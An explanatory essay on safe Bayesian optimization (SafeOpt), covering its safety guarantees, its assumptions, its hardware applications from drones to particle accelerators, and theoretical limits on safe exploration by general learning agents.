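# What safe Bayesian optimization teaches about safe exploration by general learning agents

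## How safe Bayesian optimization stays within a safety limit

Safe Bayesian optimization is a family of methods for tuning a real system by trial when some trials could do damage. Suppose an engineer has a machine with a few adjustable numbers and wants the combination that works best. The only way to learn how well a combination works is to run the machine with it. Some combinations would wreck the machine, and nobody knows beforehand exactly which ones. The method has to find a good combination without testing any that would wreck the machine.

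Machine learning researchers call the wider problem safe exploration, which means learning by trying new actions while avoiding unacceptable harm during the learning itself. In the broadest version of the problem, the learner is a general agent that acts across many kinds of situation in an environment its designers do not know in advance. Tuning a machine is a very small part of that problem, but researchers have proved safety theorems for it. The theorems come with a stated probability of failure and a list of assumptions, so one can see what the safety depends on and ask how many of those assumptions would still hold for a more capable learner.

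*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the formulation that most later work has kept, along with an algorithm called SafeOpt. One of its motivating cases is a physician choosing among patterns of electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal cord injury, where some patterns help and some hurt. The safety function, f, depends on the setting x and must stay at or above a threshold h at every test. In the original version, f is also the function to maximize, so "unsafe" means "performs unacceptably badly".

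*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) separates safety from performance, because in robotics the two often don't coincide. A controller with aggressive gains can follow its path closely on average and still overshoot. The method allows several safety functions alongside the performance measure, and each can be any quantity that an experiment returns, such as the smallest distance between the robot and an obstacle during a run. A setting is safe only if every safety function meets its limit.

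Safe Bayesian optimization has to respect the limits at every test. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from constrained Bayesian optimization, in which only the final answer has to respect them. A constrained optimizer may overheat the reactor several times while it works out which temperatures are too high, whereas a safe optimizer has to work that out from tests that never overheat it.

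### Predicting settings that nobody has tested

Safe Bayesian optimization uses most of the same methods as ordinary Bayesian optimization, which has no safety requirement. *Exploring Bayesian Optimization* (Agnihotri and Batra, 2020) introduces the ordinary version with the example of a prospector looking for the spot with the most gold along a line of unexplored ground. Drilling is expensive and each hole shows the gold at only one spot, so the prospector must estimate how much lies between the holes. A statistical model makes these estimates, a rule uses them to choose where to drill next, and each result updates the model.

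The model is usually a Gaussian process. Infinitely many curves pass through or near any handful of measurements, and a Gaussian process assigns probabilities to them, as *A Visual Exploration of Gaussian Processes* (2019) explains. For each untested setting x, this gives a predicted value μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), the standard deviation of the prediction. The uncertainty is small near a measurement and rises to its level before any data were collected as x moves far from all measurements.

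What fixes the probabilities is a function called the kernel, k(x, x′), which measures how strongly the values at two settings go together. With the usual kernels the similarity falls as the distance between the settings grows, which is a way of writing down the belief that similar settings give similar results. Given a list y of measurements, and taking the prior guess to be zero everywhere, the formulas are

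μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K is the table of kernel values between every pair of tested settings, k(x) is the column of kernel values between x and each tested setting, s² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The measured values y appear only in the first formula, so once the kernel is fixed, the uncertainty at a setting depends on which settings were tested and how noisy the measurements were, not on the results.

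For example, suppose the kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two settings, the noise variance is 0.01, and the engineer has run a single test, with a result of 2.0. At the tested setting, the prediction is 1.98 with a standard deviation of 0.10. Half a unit away, the prediction is 1.75 and the standard deviation is 0.48. One unit away, they are 1.20 and 0.80. Three units away, the measurement provides no useful information, so the prediction is 0.02 and the standard deviation is back to 1.0, its value before the test.

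A safety argument can use a confidence band around the prediction, with lower bound ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) and upper bound u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x), where β sets the band's width. With β = 2, the lower bound in the example is 1.78 at the tested setting, 0.79 half a unit away, and −0.39 one unit away. If the safety threshold is 0, the setting half a unit away counts as safe, but the one a full unit away does not, even though its predicted value of 1.20 is well above the threshold.

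The band has a demanding job. An ordinary 95% interval concerns one setting at one moment, whereas a safe optimizer consults its band at every setting, after every test. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, state the requirement exactly: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true function must lie inside the band at all settings and at all times at once, where δ is a failure probability that the user picks. The true function is fixed in this set-up, and all the chance comes from the noise in the measurements. The multiplier most common in current analyses is

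β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)))

where R describes the size of the noise, γ is the most information that the tests so far could have yielded about the function, and B is an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, a number measuring how complex the function is relative to the Gaussian process model. More noise, a more complex function or a smaller tolerance for failure all widen the band. (Most practitioners set β to a round number such as 2 instead, which has consequences for the guarantee that belong with the discussion of smoothness.)

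An ordinary Bayesian optimizer uses such a band optimistically. One popular rule, GP-UCB, tests wherever the upper bound is highest, which can be because the prediction is good there or because nobody has tested there. This is sensible for a prospector, who loses only the drilling expense on a dry hole, but it is risky on a machine that can break, because the rule favors settings whose effects are unknown. Sui and colleagues point out that GP-UCB doesn't restrict what it tests, and in their simulations a number of its tests fell below the safety threshold.

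### SafeOpt, step by step

SafeOpt still chooses tests optimistically, but only from settings that have passed a pessimistic safety check. It starts from a safe seed, one or more settings that the engineer already knows to be safe. Without a seed, it would have no first test to run, because no setting would pass the check before the model has any data.

The second ingredient is a limit on how fast the safety function can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two settings x and x′, the values f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most L times the distance between them. This means the function's slope is never steeper than L. If a patient's comfort score can change by at most 3 points per milliamp, and the score at some current is certainly 6 points above the safety limit, then every current within 2 milliamps must also be acceptable, even if it has never been tested.

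The rule by which SafeOpt certifies a new setting is this arithmetic with the confidence bound put in for the unknown true value. A setting x′ is safe if there is an already certified setting x such that

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two. In words: take the worst plausible value at x, subtract the worst possible drop on the way to x′, and see whether the result still clears the threshold. All settings that pass make up the safe set, and SafeOpt never tests outside it. After each test the algorithm recomputes the bounds and applies the rule again. It also keeps the tightest bounds it has ever had at each setting, by intersecting each new interval with the old one, so the safe set can grow or stay the same but never shrinks.

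That settles where a test may happen. Choosing among the permitted settings takes two more sets.

The first consists of potential maximizers, which are certified settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. If one setting is sure to achieve at least 1.5, a setting that can achieve at most 1.2 is excluded because it cannot be the best.

The second consists of potential expanders, the certified settings where a good result might enlarge the safe set. To find them, SafeOpt runs the certification rule with the upper bound in place of the lower one. A certified setting x is an expander if u(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ not yet in the safe set. This version of the rule is deliberately optimistic about what testing x might reveal, but it doesn't reduce safety, because x has already passed the pessimistic version.

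SafeOpt picks, from the two sets combined, the setting with the widest confidence interval, tests it, updates the Gaussian process and repeats. The user can stop once the widest interval among the candidates is narrower than a chosen accuracy ε, and then take the certified setting with the highest lower bound as the answer.

Expanders are needed because an optimizer that is restricted to the safe set and looks only for the maximum tends not to enlarge that set. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a version of GP-UCB restricted in this way. They drew 100 random functions on a 50 by 50 grid of settings, started from 100 different safe seeds for each function, and gave each method 100 tests. The restricted GP-UCB was about as safe as SafeOpt but on average ended further from the best value it could have reached. In some runs, the way to a better region led through settings at the edge of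 the safe set whose values were only just above the threshold. The restricted optimizer did not test these settings because they were clearly not the maximum, so it never found the better region. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) shows the same failure with a quite different selection rule, which picks the test most informative about the maximum.

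Later versions keep the same overall plan but change how they certify settings as safe and choose which to test. Sui and colleagues had already noted that a setting can also be certified directly, without relying on a neighbour, if its own lower confidence bound clears the threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues use only this direct check in practice. They drop the Lipschitz constant L because engineers find it hard to specify and the kernel already encodes an assumption about smoothness. They prove that the resulting method is still safe, provided the confidence bounds are valid, but they no longer have a proof that it explores everything it could. Instead of searching for expanders, Bottero and colleagues calculate which permitted test would reveal the most about the safety of other settings, particularly those outside the safe set.

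Researchers still build on the original scheme, SafeOpt. Stenger and colleagues call Sui's way of identifying the safe set the most popular one. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) uses SafeOpt as its template. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies the same safe set, maximizers and expanders to tuning mobile networks. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) introduces a new way of computing the bounds and uses it in an algorithm whose sets also follow SafeOpt.

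### A run in one dimension

A simple example is a machine with one dial that goes from 0 to 10. The safety threshold is h = 0, the Lipschitz constant is L = 1, and the safety function is also the function to maximize. The true function, which the algorithm is not given, is 1.6 at a dial setting of 2, rises to 1.8 at 2.5, falls to 1.1 at 3.5 and 0.3 at 4.5, and crosses zero at 4.8. It is negative from there to 6, so those settings would break the machine. It then rises to 2.0 at 8, its highest value on the dial.

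The safe seed is 2. Before any test, the algorithm knows only that the function's value there is at or above the threshold of zero. The value could be exactly zero, so the algorithm can't infer that any neighbouring point is safe, and it has to test the seed first. Suppose that after this test the confidence interval for the value at 2 runs from 1.5 to 1.7. The function can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, so it must be at or above zero everywhere within 1.5 units of the seed. The safe set is now the interval from 0.5 to 3.5.

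The algorithm works outward from the seed on both sides, but this example follows only the right. Suppose the Gaussian process is still uncertain at 3.5, with an interval from −0.4 to 2.4. The model alone would not certify this setting as safe, but the Lipschitz rule does, based on the measurement at 2. The setting is a potential maximizer because its upper bound of 2.4 exceeds the 1.5 already established. It is also a potential expander because a value of 2.4 there would show that every setting up to 5.9 is safe. SafeOpt tests it because its interval is 2.8 wide, compared with 0.2 at the seed.

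The result narrows the interval at 3.5 to between 1.0 and 1.2. This setting cannot be the maximum, since 1.2 is less than 1.5. But its lower bound of 1.0 is enough to certify settings up to one unit further along the dial, so the safe set now extends to 4.5.

Suppose the model's interval at 4.5 runs from −0.6 to 1.4. The upper bound is below 1.5, so this setting cannot be the maximum, and an optimizer restricted to a fixed safe set would spend its remaining tests around 2 and 3. But SafeOpt tests 4.5 as an expander, because a value of 1.4 there would extend the safe set to 5.9. After the test, the interval is 0.2 to 0.4. The lower bound of 0.2 extends the safe set by 0.2, to 4.7.

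The safe set can grow only a little more on this side of the gap. The true value at 4.5 is 0.3, so repeating the test there until the noise averages out would push the lower bound towards 0.3 and the edge of the safe set towards 4.8, where the function crosses zero. The safe set will not grow past that point. To certify the setting 8 from 4.7, the algorithm would need a lower bound of 3.3 at 4.7, but the true value there is 0.1. Neither more tests nor better-chosen ones would help, because any certificate that reached across the gap would also cover the unsafe settings in between, which are nearer.

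So SafeOpt returns something close to 2.5, with a value near 1.8, and the peak at 8 stays undiscovered. This is the intended behaviour. The only ways across are to test an unsafe setting or to be told about a safe one on the far side, in which case the algorithm would have a second seed and could work outward from there too. (With two dials in place of one, the unsafe region might have an end, and then the safe set could grow around it.)

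### What the guarantee promises

The example shows why the guarantee cannot refer to the best setting overall. Sui and colleagues define the standard of comparison by imagining an algorithm that has learned the function to within ε at every setting it is allowed to test. The algorithm starts from the seed and adds every x′ for which some x already in the set satisfies f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. It repeats this step from the enlarged set until there is nothing new to add. The resulting reachable safe set contains every setting that could ever be certified by working outward from the seed. In the one-dial example with ε = 0.1, the set's right-hand edge is exactly 4.7.

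The reachable safe set leaves out some safe settings, such as 8. Berkenkamp and colleagues still call it the best one can do without violating the constraints, given that the algorithm estimates the function only to within ε and can generalize only by using the Lipschitz constant.

The theorem then gives two guarantees, which hold jointly with probability at least 1 − δ. No test in the entire run is unsafe, and after enough tests the setting SafeOpt recommends is within ε of the best setting in the reachable safe set.

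δ bounds the probability of any unsafe test during the whole run, however long. If δ is 0.01, a run has at least a 99% chance of containing no unsafe tests. This is a much stronger guarantee than a 1% chance of failure per test, which would make at least one failure more likely than not over a hundred tests.

The safety half of the guarantee follows almost directly from the confidence bounds. SafeOpt tests only settings that its rule certifies as safe. These settings are all safe if the confidence band contains the true function at every setting and at every step, and L is an upper limit on the function's slope. If L is correct, the probability of an unsafe test is therefore at most the probability that the band fails to contain the function.

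The proof of optimality starts from the fact that, while the safe set stays the same, each test reduces the uncertainty among the candidates, because the algorithm always tests the candidate with the widest interval. Eventually every interval among the expanders is narrower than ε. Then either the next test enlarges the safe set and the process repeats on the larger set, or the algorithm has already certified everything in the reachable safe set. On a finite grid, the safe set can grow only finitely many times. After it stops growing, the intervals among the maximizers narrow in the same way, and the algorithm can identify a setting within ε of the best.

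How many tests is "enough"? The theorem gives the smallest number t for which

t / (βγ) ≥ C(N + 1) / ε²

where N is the number of settings in the reachable safe set (computed as if measurement were perfect), C is a constant that depends on the noise, and β and γ are as before, except that β in this formula stands for the square of the multiplier used above. Asking for twice the accuracy multiplies the requirement by at least four. The figures this produces are enormous. For a reachable safe set of 1,000 settings, a noise level of 0.1 and an accuracy of 0.1, the right-hand side comes to about 173,000, and one still has to multiply by β and γ. The simulations of Sui and colleagues ran for 100 tests and did well. So the bound is a worst-case ceiling, and it shows that the search ends without giving much idea of when. The safety half is different in this respect: it applies from the first test,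 and a user who stops early loses some performance and no safety.

### The conditions behind the guarantee

All of this holds only under certain conditions. Some are stated as assumptions in the theorem, and others are built into the problem setup, where they are easier to overlook.

- There is a safe seed. Before learning starts, somebody must supply at least one setting that really does clear the threshold. If the seed is wrong, the first test may be the accident.

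- The safety function is something one can measure. Each test has to return a number saying how far the system was from the limit, with noise of a known size. The threshold h must be known too, and every kind of harm that matters has to show up in one of the measured quantities.

- The smoothness of the safety function is known. The original SafeOpt needs both an upper limit on the slope, L, and a bound on the RKHS norm to compute valid confidence bounds. Versions without L still rely on the kernel and the norm bound. Everything the algorithm concludes about a setting it has not tested comes from here.

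- Trials reset. Each test starts from the same conditions as the last, and nothing that happens in one trial changes what a setting will do in the next. Sui and colleagues say that they restrict themselves to problems where "decisions do not cause state transitions", and they credit this restriction with the simpler algorithm and the stronger guarantee. Stenger and colleagues describe the same thing from the engineer's side. The controller being tuned already handles the moment-to-moment dynamics, so a whole run of the machine collapses into a single number attached to a single setting.

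- There are few dimensions. SafeOpt works on a finite list of settings and checks its rule across that list. With two parameters at 50 levels each, the list has 2,500 entries. With ten parameters it has nearly 10¹⁷. Fiedler and colleagues name this dependence on a discrete search space as one of the main obstacles to wider use, and Stenger and colleagues put the usual number of parameters in controller tuning at fewer than ten.

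## What the successful applications have in common

Engineers have run safe Bayesian optimization on real machines since 2015. They could supply nearly everything on the list above in the applications that went well, and they could usually tell afterwards which item had been wrong when an application went badly.

### A drone with two gains

The first robot to run SafeOpt was a small four-rotor drone. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause tuned two numbers in the drone's position controller that set how strongly it reacts to being in the wrong place and to its own speed. In each test the drone had five seconds to move one metre while overhead cameras recorded its motion. The score penalized position error, speed, tilt, rotation and control effort.

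The researchers supplied the safe seed, a pair of gains that flew the drone poorly but stably. A test counted as unsafe if the drone flew significantly worse than it had with those gains. The threshold had to be somewhat below the seed's score, or the safe set could not have grown. The search range held 10,000 combinations and deliberately included some that were certain to cause a crash. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer would have begun with one of those, because the model was most uncertain there. SafeOpt ran 30 tests, or two and a half minutes of measured flight, and none was unsafe. The drone's starting position varied slightly between tests, and the researchers treated the variation as measurement noise.

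A year later, in 2016, the same group had a crash. Berkenkamp and colleagues were tuning a more sophisticated controller, again with two parameters, and at first scored it on position error alone. The safety threshold was still a minimum score. The algorithm certified very aggressive settings as safe, which amplify the noise in the drone's measurements, and the run ended at the first serious crash. The researchers blamed the safety function, because position error did not capture the danger. They added a second limit, a cap of 0.5 radians per second on how fast the drone may rotate, and the algorithm then stopped short of the dangerous region. The cap left little room, since the manoeuvre is hard to fly at all below 0.4. With similar limits, they later had the drone fly circles and raised its speed from 1 to 1.8 metres per second without an unsafe test.

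### Accelerators, one line at a time

SafeOpt works well with two parameters, but a particle accelerator has hundreds. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) gets round this problem by searching one line at a time. The method takes the best setting found so far, picks a direction, and runs SafeOpt only on the line through that setting in that direction. It then moves to the best point on the line and picks a new direction. A few hundred points cover a line adequately, however many parameters the machine has. The drawback is that some safe settings become harder to reach. If the safe region is U-shaped, SafeOpt can work its way round the bend, but a straight line from one arm to the other passes through unsafe settings.

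One successful application tuned SwissFEL, a Swiss machine that accelerates electrons to produce very short X-ray pulses. Machine experts chose 5 to 40 parameters to tune. Each measurement averaged ten readings, taken at 25 per second, and 600 steps took about 15 minutes. The optimization method achieved a higher pulse energy than the experts' previous setting, and its safe version stayed within the limit throughout.

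That limit was a minimum pulse energy, which matters to the scientists using the beam. Stray electrons are a more obvious hazard because they can damage equipment, but the monitors that detect them were out of use at the time for technical reasons. The 2019 run is therefore good evidence that the method can respect a limit on a complicated machine, but it doesn't show whether the method can limit stray electrons, the hazard that most needed a limit. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues returned to SwissFEL with 16 loss monitors working and observed no losses, as reported in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (2022).

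The 2022 paper also covers a harder case, a high-intensity proton accelerator at the same institute. Its protection system shuts off the beam if any of many sensor signals passes its limit. The researchers treated 224 of these signals as safety functions, mostly temperatures, currents and beam losses. Where a signal had both a warning level and a shutdown level, they used the warning level as the algorithm's limit. The algorithm adjusted the strengths of focusing magnets, each within the range that operators normally use.

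They began cautiously, with five magnets and a weak beam. Nelder-Mead, a standard search method, and an unrestricted version of their own algorithm both lacked a safety check, and they triggered shutdowns at steps 12 and 19. None of the safe versions triggered a shutdown. The evolutionary search CMA-ES, which also had no safety check, crossed a warning level but finished its run and reached about the same final result as the safe methods.

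At full production intensity, with 16 magnets, the main version of the safe method finished two runs without a shutdown. Another safe version, which adjusts one magnet at a time, triggered a shutdown after about 110 steps. Kirschner and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that they had merged all 224 signals into one to save computing time, by taking whichever was closest to its limit. Such a maximum can have kinks even when every signal is smooth, and a model built for smooth functions will then underestimate the uncertainty. The other is that noise may have pushed a signal that was already very near its limit over it, since this early configuration had no safety margin. They recommend a wider margin and a model that allows for faster changes in such cases.

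### Cars, legged robots, patients and phone networks

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) reports tests on an Opel Astra. The researchers first tuned one controller parameter from a conservative starting value, then used the results to choose a safe seed for tuning all three. They certified settings with two Lipschitz constants, chosen from expert knowledge and simulation, and set one of them to 4 in the first experiment and 10 in the second. Neither experiment had a safety violation. The best controller from the first scored 70% better than the starting one, and the second experiment improved on its own starting set by about 28%. A copilot could inspect the algorithm's plots during the drive. Some corrupted data points reached the optimizer and influenced its choices, and the researchers could not correct this until they had the logs. The corruption caused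 no safety violation, but the theorem does not account for incorrect sensor readings.

Fewer studies have been published on legged robots. The review by Stenger and colleagues lists two that used safe exploration on hardware. Widmer and colleagues (2023) tuned a legged robot's controller while accounting for changing outside conditions. Yang and colleagues (2022) studied a two-legged robot, and the review cites their work as an example of using simulation to find a robust starting point before tuning on the real machine.

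Medicine was one of the original motivations for SafeOpt, but it is not well represented among the applications, at least in engineering journals. The same review lists 17 medical studies on hardware, covering exoskeletons, prostheses, surgical systems and one case of nerve stimulation. None of them appears in its list of studies with safe exploration, and the nerve stimulation study used ordinary Bayesian optimization. The review concentrated on robotics and control venues, so it could easily have missed clinical work.

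Mobile networks are a newer candidate. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), two researchers at Ericsson tune either the tilt of an antenna or the width of its beam. The safety function counts the users whose signal is strong enough, and the safe seed comes from engineers' experience with antennas already in service. The researchers ran all their tests in a simulator, on 15 artificial networks with ten starting points each and a budget of 60 tests per run. Borrowing data from a similar antenna let the algorithm find the best tilt about seven tests sooner. That could save a week on a live network, where operators often collect performance figures once a day. The researchers also scaled each function by its true minimum and maximum, which they would not know on a live network. Their results therefore show a gain in speed, but the method's safety on real antennas is still untested.

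### How engineers set the bounds in practice

The September 2026 review by Stenger and colleagues covers 110 papers, published up to 2025, in which researchers used Bayesian optimization to tune controllers on real hardware. Of these, 57 used the method without extensions, and only 16 used safe exploration. By the review's categories, six of those 16 involved laboratory demonstrations, such as drones and balancing pendulums, five involved industrial or scientific machines, and two involved legged robots. The other three involved a soft gripper, a hockey-playing robot and a racing car. Most work in the field tunes fewer than ten parameters, so the accelerators, with up to 40, are exceptions.

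The review also reports that practitioners mostly choose the width of the confidence bounds by rule of thumb, fixing the multiplier β at 2 or 3. They rarely know the norm bound that the theorem's formula needs, and the formula often gives bounds too wide to be useful. They also tend to fix the kernel by hand before the run, usually with a short length-scale (the distance over which results at two settings stay related), so the algorithm expands the safe set in small steps. Stenger and colleagues judge that such choices often invalidate the theoretical guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour.

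Berkenkamp and colleagues describe a fixed β as roughly limiting the chance of failure per test, which is a weaker guarantee than the theorem's limit for the whole run. With β = 2, a setting exactly on the edge of the safe set has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, if the model is right. Thirty tests on the edge, with independent errors, would then include at least one unsafe test about half the time. Real runs do better because many of their tests lie well inside the safe set and engineers tend to choose pessimistic values for everything else.

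If those other values are wrong, even a careful β won't help. The review cites a 2019 study in which Wischnewski and colleagues used the method to learn how much acceleration an autonomous race car's planner could demand. They reported safety violations and attributed them to wrong settings in the Gaussian process. Kirschner and colleagues show how this can happen, using an artificial function and three length-scales. With the longest, the model extrapolated too far from the first good result, and the algorithm then tested an unsafe input.

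### What the engineers did and what the algorithm did

The parameter boxes in these applications were small because people had already narrowed the search. The drone's designers had reduced flying to a few controller gains, and other controllers handled the remaining directions and kept the drone in the air. At SwissFEL, experts picked a few dozen parameters out of hundreds, and at the proton accelerator, the researchers agreed on the allowed ranges with people who knew the machine. A safe seed was also easy to find, because people had already got these machines working and the task was to improve them.

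Each machine also had a sensor that could detect a problem before damage occurred. A drone rotates too fast before it crashes, and a collimator (a block that trims the edges of the beam) warms up before it fails. Finding the right quantity to measure took knowledge of the machine, and the 2016 crash shows that even specialists can choose the wrong one at first.

The trials were short, and each had little effect on the next. The drone roughly returns to its starting state between tests, but the accelerators never do, so the researchers adjusted the magnets and waited for the machine's feedback systems to settle before taking a reading. This ensured that the reading reflected the current setting. Larger changes needed longer waits. On the proton accelerator, a version of the algorithm that could jump anywhere in the safe set took about one and a half times as long as the version with limited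 steps.

Within this frame, the algorithm decided where to test next from noisy data, sometimes in dozens of dimensions, and at SwissFEL it beat the experts' own setting. It also avoided tests that went badly for other optimizers. But there have been too few runs to confirm a failure probability as small as the theorem's δ is meant to be. For instance, two clean runs at full intensity are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 78% per run. A claim that the rate is 1% therefore has to rest on the assumptions, which the engineers supplied.

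The engineers also decided how to change the safety constraints after a violation. After the drone crashed, they added a limit on rotation, and after the beam shut down, they recommended wider margins. SafeOpt has no step for discovering that its safety function is the wrong one. People discovered this from the violations, which were tolerable because the drone was small and the accelerator's protection system is designed to stop the beam before it damages the hardware.

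## Why safe exploration is impossible without assumptions

In the applications that went well, people who knew the machine supplied the safe seed, the limits and the smoothness assumptions. A more capable learner would still need such help, because it can't learn by trial alone whether an action is ruinous without taking it. Several impossibility results apply even to learners with unlimited computing power.

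### Heaven or Hell

The simplest of these results is what *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two available actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever.

- Premise 1: The agent has tried neither action and must now take one of them.
- Premise 2: It has no prior knowledge that favours either action.
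- Premise 3: It has no other evidence, such as experience with a similar action or advice from somebody who knows.
- Premise 4: The first choice is permanent.
- Conclusion: No rule for choosing can guarantee a good outcome.

In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) gives a numerical example of an older form of the problem, which he credits to Marcus Hutter. There are two possible worlds. In the first, action A brings a reward of 0 at every step from then on, and action B brings a reward of 1. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The agent's regret is how much less reward it earned than a reference policy would have, where a policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation. The reference here is the best policy for the world the agent is in. After m steps, an agent that chose A has a regret of m in the first world and 0 in the second.

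Choosing at random doesn't avoid this. Suppose the agent picks A with probability p. It has no data yet, so p must be the same in both worlds. Its expected regret is pm in the first world and (1 − p)m in the second, and the larger of the two is at least m/2.

A learner that makes mistakes early and then improves has sublinear regret, meaning that its average regret per step shrinks towards zero. A regret of m/2 over m steps averages one half per step, however large m is. Leike calls a class of problems learnable if some algorithm guarantees sublinear regret on it. By that standard, reinforcement learning (learning from rewards by trial and error) is not learnable in general environments.

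The problem remains if the agent has a third action, doing nothing, which it knows to be harmless and which pays 1/2 per step. It can stay out of Hell for certain by taking that action forever, but its regret is still m/2 in both worlds because it never finds Heaven. So the agent can stay safe or risk Hell to learn, but it cannot guarantee both safety and good performance.

Permanent damage can occur without a trap, a state from which good outcomes can no longer be reached. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) restate the problem with rewards that have no upper or lower limit, so a single loss can be too large for any later success to offset.

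None of this applies to learning that involves only prediction. Leike describes a universal predictor that weighs every computable explanation of its data and makes a limited number of errors on any computable sequence of bits. These errors do no lasting harm because the predictor sees the correct answer after each wrong guess, and its guesses don't affect the rest of the sequence. Hutter notes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no active agent can have a similar bound. An agent's error can change what it can see and do afterwards.

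The two mirrored worlds are artificial. Real dangers usually come with some warning, and a warning is information that the argument assumes the agent lacks. An agent with good reason to think the first world 99 times likelier than the second should choose B, and it will usually do well, but it needs prior knowledge or an assumption to justify that ratio.

### A safe set that cannot grow

Safe exploration requires a safe seed, though a seed alone is not sufficient. Without one, as in the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent cannot know whether even its first action is safe. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) and *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) both make this point when they state their assumptions.

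Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, study a learner that starts with some actions it knows to be safe. In each round it takes an action, suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and gets a noisy measurement of the safety function at that action. It also learns the loss that every other action would have caused. It is given a family of candidate functions that includes the true safety function, but isn't told which one that is, so it still has to learn which other actions are safe.

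Now suppose there is a set P of actions, containing the seed, with these properties:

- Every action in P is safe.
- Perfect knowledge of the safety function on P would not certify anything outside it. For every outside action, some candidate function agrees with the true one everywhere on P and yet makes that action unsafe.
- Every action in P costs at least c more per round than the best safe action overall.

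Sridharan and Yoo prove that, in this case, any learner that reliably stays safe has a regret of at least cT after T rounds. Their proof assumes the learner is told at the outset that all of P is safe, which can only help it. As long as the learner stays in P, its measurements can at best reveal the safety function on P. For every action outside P, there remains a candidate safety function under which that action is unsafe. The learner has to be safe whichever candidate is true, so it never leaves P, and its regret grows by at least c in every round.

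In their simple example of a stuck learner, an action is a list of numbers, a, and the safety function is a weighted sum of them, f · a, with unknown weights f. The only action in the seed is zero. The weighted sum at zero is zero whatever the weights are, so measuring it repeatedly teaches the learner nothing about f. If the seed is instead a ball of radius b around zero, and the limit on f · a is b, the learner can take small steps in every direction and estimate the weights. Because the function is linear, those weights also describe actions far outside the ball. Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm then has a regret that grows roughly like √T/b. The learner's progress depends on whether measurements inside the seed carry information about actions outside it.

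Without its smoothness assumption, SafeOpt can certify only the settings it has already tested. If the Lipschitz constant has no upper limit, safety could drop by any amount between two different settings, so a test at one shows nothing about another. The Gaussian process doesn't help. If its kernel assigns zero similarity to every pair of different settings, the prediction and uncertainty at an untested setting stay at their initial values, however many tests the algorithm runs elsewhere.

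In the earlier example of a machine with one dial, the seed at 2 had a value of 1.6 and the best setting, at 8, had a value of 2.0. Without the smoothness assumption, SafeOpt would test setting 2 forever and lose 0.4 per test, or 40 over a hundred tests.

Assuming smoothness helps, but the safe set still stops at 4.8 and some of the loss remains. A function that matches the true one up to 4.8 and never changes by more than 1 per unit could be as low as −3.2 at setting 8, so no safe learner can try that setting. The best reachable value is 1.8, and the result of Sridharan and Yoo applies with c = 0.2. SafeOpt's regret is linear when measured against the best safe setting anywhere on the dial. This is consistent with the theorem of Sui and colleagues, which covers only the reachable safe set.

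To gauge how often a learner gets stuck like this, Sridharan and Yoo compare how much the learner sacrifices in each round by keeping to certified actions with how much those actions could still reveal about the safety function. If the sacrifice never exceeds a fixed multiple of the information, their algorithm can achieve low regret, given some limits on how complex the candidate functions and losses are. But if the sacrifice stays larger on average forever, no safe algorithm has sublinear regret in the simplified setting of their lower bound.

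The impossibility also depends on requiring safety in every round. If the total amount of violation only has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, the learner can try any action that might be safe and learn from the violations. Sridharan and Yoo show that this weaker requirement removes most of the difficulty. It is acceptable for a budget that can be overrun now and then, but not when one violation is enough to end the experiment.

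### An agent that has to try everything

Regret from the first step is a demanding standard, because one early mistake can count against the agent forever. Theorists have therefore looked for a weaker one. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proposed to judge an agent by how well it does from wherever it currently stands. Let V(h) be the reward the agent can expect after a history h, discounted for delay and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V*(h) be what the best possible policy could expect after the same history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

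V*(h) − V(h) → 0

with probability 1 as the history grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time goes to zero.

"Every computable environment" is a broad class. The environment never restarts, and its rules may change. In one example, the agent gets a reward only when it correctly states whether the current step number is prime or composite.

Asymptotic optimality doesn't penalize past mistakes. An agent in a trap counts as optimal because no action available to it would be better. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gives the extreme example of an agent that destroys itself on the first step, receives zero reward from then on, and still meets the definition. Leike nevertheless reviews eight notions of optimality and concludes that this is the only one that is achievable in general environments, nontrivial, and independent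 of the designer's prior beliefs. Several known agents achieve some version of it.

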